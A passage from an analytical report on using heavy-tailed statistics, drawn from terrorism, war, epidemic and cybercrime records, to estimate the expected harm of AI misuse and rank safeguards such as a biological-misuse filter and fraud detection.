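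For quantities that can't be negative, such as deaths, the theorem rules out only an upper limit on the mean, and only when there is no cap or other restriction. An unseen extreme case can only raise the mean, so the observed cases can support a lower limit. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, develop tests that can show that a mean is above a given value without any assumption about the tail. A record of past attacks can therefore prove that a threat is large enough to deserve a safeguard, but it can't prove on its own that the threat is small enough to ignore.

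Analysts deal with an unknown tail by assuming a shape for the distribution. If severities follow one exact power law, small attacks carry information about large ones, 100 attacks are enough to estimate the tail index to within about 10%, and the mean follows from the formula. This is reasonable, but most of the information about catastrophes then comes from the assumption. The developer also has no long record of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks and has to use records of older kinds of attack, which may have had a different tail.

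### Averaging over tail indices

Suppose the developer borrows such a record and concludes that the tail index is probably 1.4, but gives a 1% credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) to an index of 0.5. With the same minimum and cap as before, the two means are 3.5 and 10,000 deaths, and the developer's expected harm per attack is:

0.99 × 3.5 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 3.5 + 100 = 103.5 deaths

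The developer gives only 1% credence to a tail index of 0.5, but that hypothesis supplies 97% of the total and decides the ranking. If the index were certain to be 1.4, the detection system would rank well ahead of the filter. Once the 0.5 hypothesis is included, the detection system has to be 28 times as effective as the filter to match it.

| Credence in a tail index of 0.5 | Expected deaths per attack | Share from the heavier-tail hypothesis | Share from attacks that kill more than 1,000 |
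|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 22% | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.5 | 74% | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 103.5 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,003 | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Two equally effective safeguards break even at a credence of about 1 in 3,250. Experts who disagree about whether the credence should be 1% or 10% will differ tenfold in their estimates of expected harm, but they will rank the safeguards the same way. The ranking changes only if the credence is below about 1 in 3,250, and few people can say what would justify 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

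Averaging the tail indices before calculating the mean leaves out almost all of the expected harm, because the mean rises much faster when the index falls than it drops when the index rises. The average index is 1.39, which gives a mean of only 3.6 deaths. An analyst who reports a single best estimate of the tail index makes the same mistake.

The mixture also has a heavier tail than an index of 1.39 would suggest. For small attacks, the chance of exceeding a given severity comes mainly from the likelier hypothesis. But that chance falls faster with severity under the likelier hypothesis than under the other one. Beyond about 165 deaths, most of the chance comes from the other hypothesis, and the mixture behaves more and more like a power law with an index of 0.5. Without a cap, any credence in an index of 1 or below would make the expected harm infinite. *Statistical Consequences of Fat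 Tails* (Taleb, 2020) has a chapter on power laws whose exponent is random.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman drew a much stronger conclusion from the same kind of averaging in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee people in the future one extra unit of consumption. Under his assumptions, the amount has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

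1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to someone who has less. In the utility function that Weitzman used, its value is proportional to c^−η, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, the unit is worth 10,000 times as much to a person left with 1% of today's consumption.
2. Future consumption is uncertain. Its logarithm follows a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but nobody knows how wide that distribution is.
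3. People have to estimate the width from a limited amount of data, so they average over the possible widths. The average of many normal distributions is a Student's t distribution, and its tail follows a power law.
4. To get the expected value of the extra unit, one multiplies its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level and adds up the results. As consumption approaches zero, the value grows much faster than the probability shrinks. If the power law has a tail index of 3, a fall to 0.01% of today's consumption is 8 times less likely than a fall to 1%, but the extra unit is worth 10,000 times more there.
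5. The sum is therefore infinite for any finite amount of data.

To keep the expected value finite, Weitzman put a floor under consumption, tied to the value people place on staying alive, and proved that the expected value grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. A cost-benefit analysis then depends mostly on where the analyst puts the floor, and there is almost no evidence about where it should go.

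The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Otherwise, the sum is finite. For example, suppose the chance that consumption falls below c is proportional to c³, so that each tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely. With η at 2, the probability now shrinks faster than the value grows, and the extra unit is worth only three times what it would be worth today. Nordhaus also found it implausible that a society would pay an unlimited amount to remove a tiny chance of ruin.

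Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, focused on the utility function in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He argued that the value of an extra unit of consumption must have an upper limit. With that limit, people's willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. The same thing can happen with attacks. The exponential distribution and the Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 from earlier both have a mean of 100 deaths. If deaths are capped at 500 per attack, and any attack that would have killed more is counted as killing 500, the exponential's mean falls to 99 and the Pareto's to 95. The exponential puts more probability on moderately bad attacks, and the cap removes more of the Pareto's far tail. Pindyck also pointed to other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear and biological terrorism.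 A society can't give up nearly everything it has to prevent each one.

These replies refute the infinite result, but they weaken Weitzman's point about the floor less. Pindyck's upper limit makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the size of the limit.

### What survives when deaths are capped and counted equally

The developer's problem lacks both of the features that produce Weitzman's infinity. The developer counts a million deaths as a million times as bad as one, so there is no multiplier that explodes near the worst case. And the population of the world limits the harm. (Someone who thinks the end of humanity is far worse than eight billion separate deaths would bring part of the multiplier back, though any finite penalty still gives a finite answer.)

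The third step of Weitzman's argument still holds, because averaging over an unknown spread makes a tail heavier whether or not anyone is risk-averse. It matters less here, because very small credences barely change the mean. With a cap of 100 million deaths, a one-in-a-million credence in a tail index of 0.5 adds only 0.01 deaths to a mean of 3.5, so the developer can ignore that credence without proving it is zero.

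More extreme hypotheses can matter at smaller credences, but they are also easier to rule out. With a tail index close to zero, an attack would be as likely to kill between 10 million and 100 million people as between 1 and 10, and the mean would be 5.4 million deaths. A one-in-a-million credence in this hypothesis would add 5.4 deaths to the expected value, more than the original 3.5. But an eighth of all attacks would then kill more than 10 million people, and the chance of seeing no attack that deadly in 100 would be about 1 in 600,000.

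Evidence lowers credence in an index of 0.5 almost as quickly, provided that the power law holds exactly. Under an index of 1.4, 96% of attacks kill fewer than 10 people, and under 0.5 only 68% do. Each attack that kills fewer than 10 is therefore some evidence against 0.5, the heavier tail. After eleven such attacks in a row, a developer who started with 1% credence in 0.5 should be down to about 1 in 4,100, which is low enough that this unlikely hypothesis no longer determines the ranking and the detection system comes first.

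Expected values are especially hard to estimate when the tail changes shape beyond the range of observed attacks. Suppose severities follow an index of 1.4 up to 1,000 deaths and an index of 0.5 from there to the cap, perhaps because an attacker who can get that far can get much further. The mean is then about 23 deaths, and attacks that kill more than 1,000 people account for 86% of it. An equally effective filter ranks first only if the developer's credence in this hypothesis is above about 16%, a higher threshold than for the plain index of 0.5. But attacks that kill fewer than 1,000 people can't lower that credence, however many there are, because an index of 1.4 all the way to the cap predicts them equally well. Only one attack in 16,000 is large enough to help distinguish the two hypotheses, so the developer has to look for evidence in records of very large past attacks and disasters.

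## Historical records of terrorism, war and epidemics

Terrorism has the fullest record of deliberate attacks, with a tail index of about 1.4. In the running example, the filter and an equally effective detection system tie at an index of about 1.06, so terrorism's index puts the detection system first. Wars, epidemics and the few chemical and biological attacks on record have indices nearer 0.5, which would put the filter first. The developer has to judge which of these kinds of event AI-enabled attacks will resemble, and how far to trust each estimate.

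### Terrorist attacks since 1968

The RAND-MIPT database lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The deadliest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people by the database's count. The next deadliest, a set of truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this database as their main source to study whether an attack the size of 9/11 was a fluke or something to expect occasionally, given the history of terrorism.

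Only 994 of those attacks killed 10 people or more. Above that level, a power law with a density exponent of 2.4 fits well, which means a tail index of 1.4, so an attack that kills at least 100 people is 25 times rarer than one that kills at least 10.

To get from this fit to a probability, they used the bootstrap:

1. Remove 9/11 from the record, because a curve fitted to an event is a poor test of whether the event was surprising.
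2. Draw attacks at random from the rest, with repeats allowed, until there is an artificial record of the same length.
3. Fit a power law to the tail of the artificial record, and calculate the chance that at least one attack in 40 years would kill 2,749 people or more.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the answers. Their spread gives an interval.

The average was 30% when the tail always started at 10 deaths. When the procedure also chose where the tail started, the average was 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Clauset and Woodard then tried two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, which eventually fall faster than any power law but can follow one closely over a limited range. The log-normal gave 11% and the stretched exponential gave 19%. A standard test found no significant difference in how well the three curves fit the data. Since even the lowest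 estimate was 11%, they concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier.

The three curves agree to within a factor of about three because they all pass close to the same data. The developer is interested in attacks hundreds of times deadlier than 9/11, where no data constrain the curves.

At an index of 1.4, attacks that kill more than 1,000 people account for 6% of expected deaths in the running example. The actual share has been similar. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), an earlier study of the same database, covered 9,101 deadly attacks up to June 2006, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. That comes to about 40,000 deaths, 7% of them from the attack on New York.

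But a different choice of attacks can reverse the ranking. Before 1998 the database covered mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target came from different countries. For these alone, Clauset and Woodard found a tail index of about 0.92, which raises the share of deaths from attacks above 1,000 in the running example from 6% to 78%. The Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave an index of 1.9 for attacks that killed at least 39 people. When Clauset and colleagues counted injuries together with deaths, they found an index of 1.02 for the rich countries of the OECD and 1.51 for the rest of the world. Some of these differences may come from what the compilers chose to record, but a developer who expects AI-enabled attackers to cross borders or target rich countries has some reason to use an index near 1.

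### Disagreements about the fit

The journal printed six comments on Clauset and Woodard's paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several argued that the power law fits mid-sized attacks well but fits the largest ones worse as a result.

Mohler (2013) examined bombings, which contributed more to the estimated risk than any other weapon. Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of a bombing the size of 9/11 at 0.37 over the 40 years, but Mohler noticed that their curve fit the deadliest 40 to 50 bombings poorly. Their procedure picks the starting point of the tail by minimizing the largest gap between the fitted and observed probabilities. Both probabilities are tiny for the deadliest attacks, so even a bad fit there leaves only a small gap. When Mohler fitted a second power law to the 43 bombings above 80 deaths, the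 estimate fell to about 0.04. The evidence for a break in the distribution was modest (p = 0.07), and he chose the breakpoint by eye. He also warned that 40 to 50 events might be too few to estimate a tail.

Reich and Porter (2013) used a generalized Pareto distribution, which has an extra parameter that lets the curve bend. Their results changed dramatically depending on the threshold above which they fitted the distribution.

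| Attacks included | Number of attacks | Tail index | Chance of an attack the size of 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 1.8 | 8.9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 2.9 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | No heavy tail | About 0 |

Reich and Porter doubted that all 853 attacks were comparable to 9/11, and they compared the problem to extreme rainfall. In the southern United States, most rain comes from thunderstorms but the extremes come mostly from tropical storms, so a record of thunderstorms may be a poor guide to the extremes.

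In a *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that the power law was the only tail model with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. They added that a higher threshold leaves fewer attacks, so a flexible curve can easily fit noise. But they agreed that statistics offers no clear way to choose the threshold or to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes.

The lowest estimates have a further problem for the developer. All these fits leave out 9/11, which is right for testing whether it was an outlier but wrong for forecasting. Fitted to only the 33 attacks above 100 deaths, Reich and Porter's model gives an attack as large as 9/11 a chance of at most about 0.2%, yet one happened. Either the tail is heavier than the model implies, or 9/11 came from a different process with its own frequency, which is very hard to estimate from a single event. Clauset and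 Woodard put 9/11 back into the record for their forecasts.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran the same bootstrap on artificial data whose true tail they knew. In two of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

### Chemical and biological attacks

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used much heavier tails to argue that the worst biological attacks deserve priority. Their exponents were 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism and 0.41 for war, the same value Hanson had used for war. Both are tail indices, since a density exponent below 1 would make the probabilities add up to infinity unless the distribution were capped. The war exponent comes from a fit to the share of 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 that exceeded each number of deaths.

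The 0.5 appears to come from Clauset and colleagues, who report a density exponent of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2, for chemical and biological attacks. The estimate is based on 19 attacks and counts injuries as well as deaths. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack in Tokyo accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties. It killed about a dozen people, and Clauset and colleagues call its casualty count "erroneously high". By a rough calculation, leaving out this attack would raise the index only to about 0.6. But sarin is a chemical agent, not a biological one, and an index for casualties may not hold for deaths.

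Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this power law to human extinction. At an index of 0.5, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or about 1 in 71,000. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size would lead to extinction, which gives an annual risk of 1.4 in a million. The chance of an attack that large rises to about 1 in 800 if the index is one standard error lower, and falls to about 1 in 6 million if it is one standard error higher. At an index of 1.4, the chance would be about 500 million times smaller than at 0.5.

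The assumption of one attack a year also inflates the estimate, because it treats every incident as having killed at least one person. The rate comes from a report that lists 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. Only two of the 66 killed anyone. One of the crimes killed one person, and the 2001 anthrax letters killed five. If the power law applies only to incidents that kill, the annual risk falls from 1.4 in a million to about 4 in 100 million.

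They then estimated the cost of each year of life saved by spending $250 billion to bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. They assumed that this would prevent 20% of deaths from ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk, since anyone building a weapon that could cause extinction would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

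| Threat | Expected number in a century | Deaths in each | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 | $25 million–$250 million |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, by the power-law estimates | 0.00005–0.00014 | Everyone | $18–$50 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated the extinction risk from an informal survey of conference participants and from an analysis of research on dangerous pathogens, which gave costs between 12 cents and $1,600. They concluded that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity measures, and that society should invest more in preventing the worst attacks. They presented the figures as order-of-magnitude guesses and recommended more research before anyone spends large sums.

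Much of this advantage comes from counting the years of life that future generations would lose to extinction, which they put at about 10^16. When they discounted future benefits at 5% a year, the power-law estimates rose to between $190,000 and $500,000 per life-year. That is still far lower than the figures for incidents and events, but it overlaps with the range for disasters.

The table also divides the benefits of one purchase among several threats, but the developer has to choose between two purchases. The table is therefore mainly evidence about where the expected harm lies.

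### A test with 66 incidents

The list of biological incidents offers a test of the tail index. If all 66 were independent draws from a Pareto distribution starting at one death, then at an index of 0.5 each would have a 3.2% chance of killing more than 1,000 people, and the chance that none did would be about 12%. At an index of 1.4, the chance that none did would be above 99%. The absence of any incident with more than 1,000 deaths therefore favours 1.4 over 0.5 by a factor of only about 8.

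A developer who began with a 1% credence in 0.5 and 99% in 1.4 should lower the credence in 0.5 to about 1 in 820. That is still above 1 in 3,250, the credence at which two equally effective safeguards break even in the running example, so the filter would still come first.

Even the factor of 8 is too high, because 64 of the incidents killed nobody and the distribution only covers incidents with at least one death. With only the two deadly incidents, the chance that neither killed more than 1,000 people is 94% at an index of 0.5 and almost 100% at 1.4. Their exact death counts, one and five, favour 1.4 by a factor of about 1.3, which would barely change the developer's initial credence, whatever it was. The 64 incidents without deaths are better evidence of how often attempts fail than of the index.

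State programmes suggest a heavier tail. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. One, a Japanese attack in China, started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. If each of the 18 killed at least 100 people, an assumption that favours the lighter tail, the chance that at least one would reach 30,000 deaths is 66% at a tail index of 0.5 and 0.6% at 1.4. That single outbreak is stronger evidence than all 66 smaller incidents together, though the death toll is uncertain and armies had resources that criminals and terrorists lacked. Whether it belongs in the developer's record depends on whether AI could give small groups some of the same abilities.

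### Wars and epidemics

Wars have heavy tails whichever dataset one uses. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reports a density exponent of 1.53, and so a tail index of 0.53, for the 51 wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Cirillo and Taleb applied the shadow mean to about 2,000 years of wars and also found a tail so heavy that the mean would be infinite without a cap on deaths.

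Single events within wars have a much lighter tail than whole wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports density exponents spread around 2.5 for events within individual wars and between 1.5 and 1.7 for whole wars, which correspond to tail indices of about 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Simulations in the same study suggest that adding up events could produce the heavier tail of whole wars. When the researchers drew random events with exponents near 2.5 and summed them into wars, the totals had exponents in the range observed for real wars.

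The index of about 1.5 for single events is close to the 1.4 for terrorist attacks. The developer may therefore need one index for a single AI-assisted attack and another for a long campaign. California and New York count harm from a single incident, which would favour the lighter tail, but a group that can repeat an attack until someone stops it could do harm on the scale of a war.

A contagious disease can keep spreading after a single attack without any further effort by the attacker. Natural epidemics show how many people this can kill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite more than 50 million deaths from the 1918 influenza and perhaps ten times as many from smallpox in the 20th century. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb studied epidemics of the past 2,500 years and again found that death tolls have an apparently infinite mean.

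In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani and colleagues measured the intensity of epidemics since 1600 and found a tail index of about 0.7. Intensity is the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. This index is not directly comparable with one for deaths, because an epidemic that kills 10 million people over 20 years has only a tenth of the intensity of one that kills as many in two years, and the same death toll counts for less when the world's population is larger. Both studies find a very heavy tail, but their indices are not interchangeable in the developer's formula.

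| Record | Tail index | Measure of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks worldwide, 1968–2007 | 1.4 | Deaths, from 10 up |
| Mainly international terrorist attacks, 1968–1997 | 0.92 | Deaths, from 1 up |
| Chemical and biological attacks, 1968–2006 | 0.5 | Deaths and injuries, from 1 up |
| Single events within wars | About 1.5 | Deaths |
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 0.53 | Battle deaths, from 7,061 up |
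| Epidemics since 1600 | About 0.7 | Deaths relative to population and duration |

Lists of epidemics leave out the many infections that never spread, and most biological attacks would probably also fail to spread. Biological attacks may therefore do little harm in almost every case, but have a very heavy tail of harm in the rare case that one starts an epidemic. Suppose ordinary attacks kill 3.5 people on average, and one attack in 10,000 starts an epidemic that kills between 1,000 and 100 million people, with a tail index of 0.7. Such an epidemic would kill about 71,000 people on average, which adds about 7 deaths to the average per attack and roughly triples it. A record of 66 incidents would almost certainly contain no such epidemic.

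### From past attackers to attackers with AI

All of these records describe attackers without capable AI. The best argument for using them anyway is that the distribution of attack severity in the terrorism record has been fairly stable. Clauset and colleagues found that the power law persisted for nearly four decades, through the fall of communism and the rise and decline of many terrorist groups. Clauset and Woodard note that the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least 10 people stayed near 8%.

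Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of another attack the size of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021 at 19–46% if attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, 4–12% if they fell to 400, and 64–94% if they rose to 10,000. Uncertainty about the number of attacks also affects the choice between a biological filter and fraud detection, because that number doesn't cancel out when the two are compared.

White (2013) gives an example of how a record of human behaviour can mislead. In 1864 nobody had assassinated an American president, so a forecast from past frequency would have predicted no assassinations in the next 40 years. But assassins killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have predicted about five more in the 20th century, but there was only one. Schoenberg (2013) adds that people may change their behaviour once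 they know of a forecast. If a frightening estimate leads developers to install a filter, the filter could make the estimate look wrong.

AI could change the tail by changing how often attackers use each weapon, even if the index for each weapon stayed the same. Clauset and colleagues estimated tail indices of 1.37 for firearms, 1.52 for explosives and 0.5 for chemical and biological weapons, which attackers used in only 0.2% of the attacks. Suppose chemical and biological attacks killed 10,000 people on average and the other attacks killed 3.5, the means in the running example for indices of 0.5 and 1.4. The 0.2% would then account for about five-sixths of all expected deaths. Doubling the number of chemical and biological attacks would nearly double the expected harm from all terrorism, while raising the total number of attacks by only 0.2%.

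One proposed explanation of the power law suggests how AI might change the index itself. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) analyses a model in which terrorist cells merge and fall apart at random. The sizes of the cells settle into a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, which is a tail index of 1.5. The model assumes that the harm a cell does is proportional to its size, so attacks have the same index. If AI made every cell ten times as destructive, the index would stay at 1.5. If AI helped large cells more, so that harm grew with size to the power of 1.5, the index would fall to 1 and the filter would overtake an equally effective detection system. AI that helped lone attackers more than large groups would raise the index and make the tail lighter, even while it increased total harm.

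Clauset and Wiegel also describe an earlier explanation by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch. In it, the potential severity of an attack grows exponentially with planning time, but the chance that the plan survives falls exponentially, because the authorities find it or the group breaks up. In the simplest version, the tail index is the rate at which plans fail divided by the rate at which their severity grows. If AI made severity grow 40% faster while plans failed at the same rate, an index of 1.4 would fall to 1. Better detection of plots could cancel this out.

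Nobody has shown that either model is right, and Clauset and Wiegel say that their assumptions are strong and possibly unrealistic. Still, both models show that the past index is a safe guide only if AI does not change certain relationships, such as the one between a group's size and the harm it can do. Similarly, Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that non-state groups have so far lacked the ability to cause a biological catastrophe, and that historical data leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build. The 66 incidents still give a rough count of how often people try, but they are much weaker evidence of how many would succeed with expert help or how far the harm would then spread.

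## Records of cybercrime losses and reported AI misuse

Records of deadly attacks leave the benefit of a biological filter uncertain by several powers of ten. The benefit of fraud detection, the developer's other option, is easier to estimate because fraud causes losses every day. Even so, estimates of total yearly losses span a factor of ten, and nobody has a good count of the share that involves AI. A safeguard against routine crime may also prevent some of the largest cyber losses, which further complicates the choice.

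### The yearly total

World cybercrime probably costs about $500 billion a year. That is the estimate of Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, and the source of the baseline that Anterola and colleagues used. Their 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and then built their own from three parts:

- **Businesses, about $200 billion.** In a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had a breach or attack within a year, and 16% of those suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money. The worst incident cost these firms £8,260 on average, which works out at $726 per business surveyed. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this by three to cover the other incidents, and scaled it up to the whole UK economy and then to the world in proportion to GDP.
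- **Individuals, about $200 billion.** A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults implied an average loss of $49 per person per year from six kinds of crime. They adjusted this for inflation and for crimes outside the survey, and again scaled it by GDP.
- **Defence, about $100 billion.** The world spends roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. They counted half of it, because the rest may pay for responses to attacks, which the business figure already includes.

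The total leaves out harms that are harder to price, such as stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

The multiplier of three is an assumption about the tail. Businesses that had any breach or attack had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst one cost anything, the business total would be a third as large, and if all 20 were equally bad, it would exceed $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a low multiplier because they think the worst incident probably causes much of the damage. By a rough calculation, 20 losses drawn from a power law add up to three times the largest, on average, when the tail index is about 0.83. At an index of 2, the multiple is seven, which would more than double the business total.

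The figure for individuals may be too low. The six kinds of crime made up 30% of cybercrime against individuals in 2019 but 14% in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues list 14% among their inputs but divide by 30%. Dividing by 14% gives about $440 billion for individuals and $740 billion in total, which is still inside their interval. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from the United Nations crime institute UNICRI, cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance figure of more than $442 billion stolen by scammers worldwide in 2024–25. That is close to the $440 billion for individuals, though the match may be a coincidence.

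Complaints to the police give a lower bound on cybercrime losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Most of the victims who complain are American, and a former head of the centre estimated that only 10–12% of victims complain. To check their own estimate, Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the centre's 2024 figure of $16.6 billion by 10 to account for unreported crime and by 3.8 to include the rest of the world, which gives about $630 billion.

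The same multiplication for 2025 gives $793 billion, a rise of more than $160 billion in one year. The rise could reflect more crime or just more complaints. It is larger than the $100 billion that AI would add if it increased cybercrime by a fifth. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that AI's effect can't be detected in the total. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and changes in whom fraud operations hire.

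Some published estimates are much higher. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which includes lost productivity and reputational harm. In one of their 2018 models, RAND's researchers reached $22.5 trillion by taking the fraction of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applying it to entire industries. Lukosiute and colleagues object that incident databases record mostly severe cases, so the model assumes that every company suffered an unusually severe incident.

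### The part that involves AI

In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. The scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to fake a celebrity's endorsement on video.

This count misses every victim who didn't notice the AI. The FBI thinks there are many such victims because investment scams as a whole took more than $8 billion, but that total doesn't show how much of the remaining loss involved AI. The count can also overstate AI's effect, since some of these scams would have worked without it. The 2025 report is the first in the centre's 25 years to have a section on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, so there is no trend to examine yet.

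The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams, which are among the costliest, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within each type of crime, the FBI's figures show a less consistent difference in average loss.

| Type of crime | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
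|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $118,500 | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,000 |
| Tech support scams | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance scams | $40,100 | $30,400 |

Losses involving AI are larger in two rows and smaller in the other two. The figure for business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, comes from only 135 complaints, so one or two large thefts could explain it. The table gives no clear sign that AI has made the typical fraud bigger.

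The developer could get a rough world figure of $17 billion a year by taking 4.3% of the $400 billion that remains after defence spending. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud in the United States alone at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). But the Federation's estimate isn't independent evidence, because it started from the FBI's data and its figures for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's.

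The choice of loss estimate can change which safeguard ranks first. In the invented example at the start, the biological filter prevented an expected $100 million of harm a year. A detection system that stopped a tenth of AI-related fraud would prevent $89 million by the FBI's count, $630 million by the Federation's estimate and $1.7 billion by the rough world figure. All three figures overstate the system's benefit, because one developer can stop only the frauds that use its own model, and some of those criminals would switch to another model.

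### Whether cyber losses have a heavy tail

The best-known evidence of a heavy tail in cyber losses is based on stolen identities, not dollars. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that the number of identities lost per incident follows a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The data covered 956 incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2008, according to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021). The index was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. Because it is below 1, doubling the period covered more than doubles the total number of stolen identities, multiplying it by about 2.7.

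Maillart and Sornette explain the tail index of 0.7 by the sizes of the organisations, which roughly follow Zipf's law, a power law with a tail index of 1. The largest possible loss grows with an organisation's size to the power of 1.3. This gives the losses a tail index of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is within the margin of error of the 0.7 estimate.

The developer needs an index for money, which depends on how a breach's cost grows with the number of identities. If every identity costs the same, the index stays at 0.7. If a breach ten times as large costs only 5.6 times as much, the index is 0.93, the break-even value in the earlier example, where losses ran from $1,000 to $1 trillion and the threshold was $1 billion. If the larger breach costs about three times as much, the index is 1.4. The same 956 incidents can therefore support either ranking. As with terrorism, a sample of this size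 probably can't show whether the far tail follows a power law or a log-normal.

The term "tail index" is easy to misread in this literature. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) follows a common convention in extreme value theory, under which a larger tail index means a heavier tail. For a power law, that index is 1 divided by a, so an index of 0.7 means that a is about 1.43. Maillart and Sornette's 0.7 is a value of a itself, which puts it on the other side of the break-even point.

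A single event can greatly increase the average loss. The 2017 WannaCry worm, ransomware that spread from computer to computer by itself, caused up to $10 billion in damage, according to a high estimate that Lukosiute and colleagues cite. One more complaint for that amount would have raised the FBI's 2025 average loss per complaint by almost half, from $20,699 to about $30,600.

Survey estimates are even more sensitive to a single large loss. Roughly 150 firms in the UK survey had a bad outcome. If all their answers counted equally, one additional loss of £10 million would have raised both the average and the estimate for all the world's businesses ninefold. Lukosiute and colleagues note that the cost data cover fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, so the estimate depends heavily on whether those firms include a very large company.

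However, $10 billion is only about 2% of the world total, which suggests a lighter tail than an index of 0.7 would give. At 0.7, with no cap, the largest loss would typically make up about a third of the total. For illustration, if the world had 20 million losses a year, averaging $20,000 and following one power law, the largest loss in ten years would typically be about $2 billion at a tail index of 1.5, $11 billion at 1.3 and $64 billion at 1.1. Under these assumptions, the high estimate for WannaCry fits an index of about 1.3. At that index and with a cap of $1 trillion, losses above $1 billion would account for only about 2% of expected harm. A safeguard that stopped only those losses would have to be more than 40 times as effective as one that stopped only smaller losses to prevent as much expected harm.

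This calculation is crude. It puts romance scams and worms on the same curve, treats WannaCry as one loss although it had many victims, and counts only direct damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, set off an economic slowdown that erases several trillion dollars of GDP. Small frauds don't set off slowdowns, so the tail of total harm could be heavier than the tail of direct losses. The tail could also have a different shape for events larger than any on record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, summarizing a July 2026 scenario study, describes a week-long blackout for 100 million people, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far.

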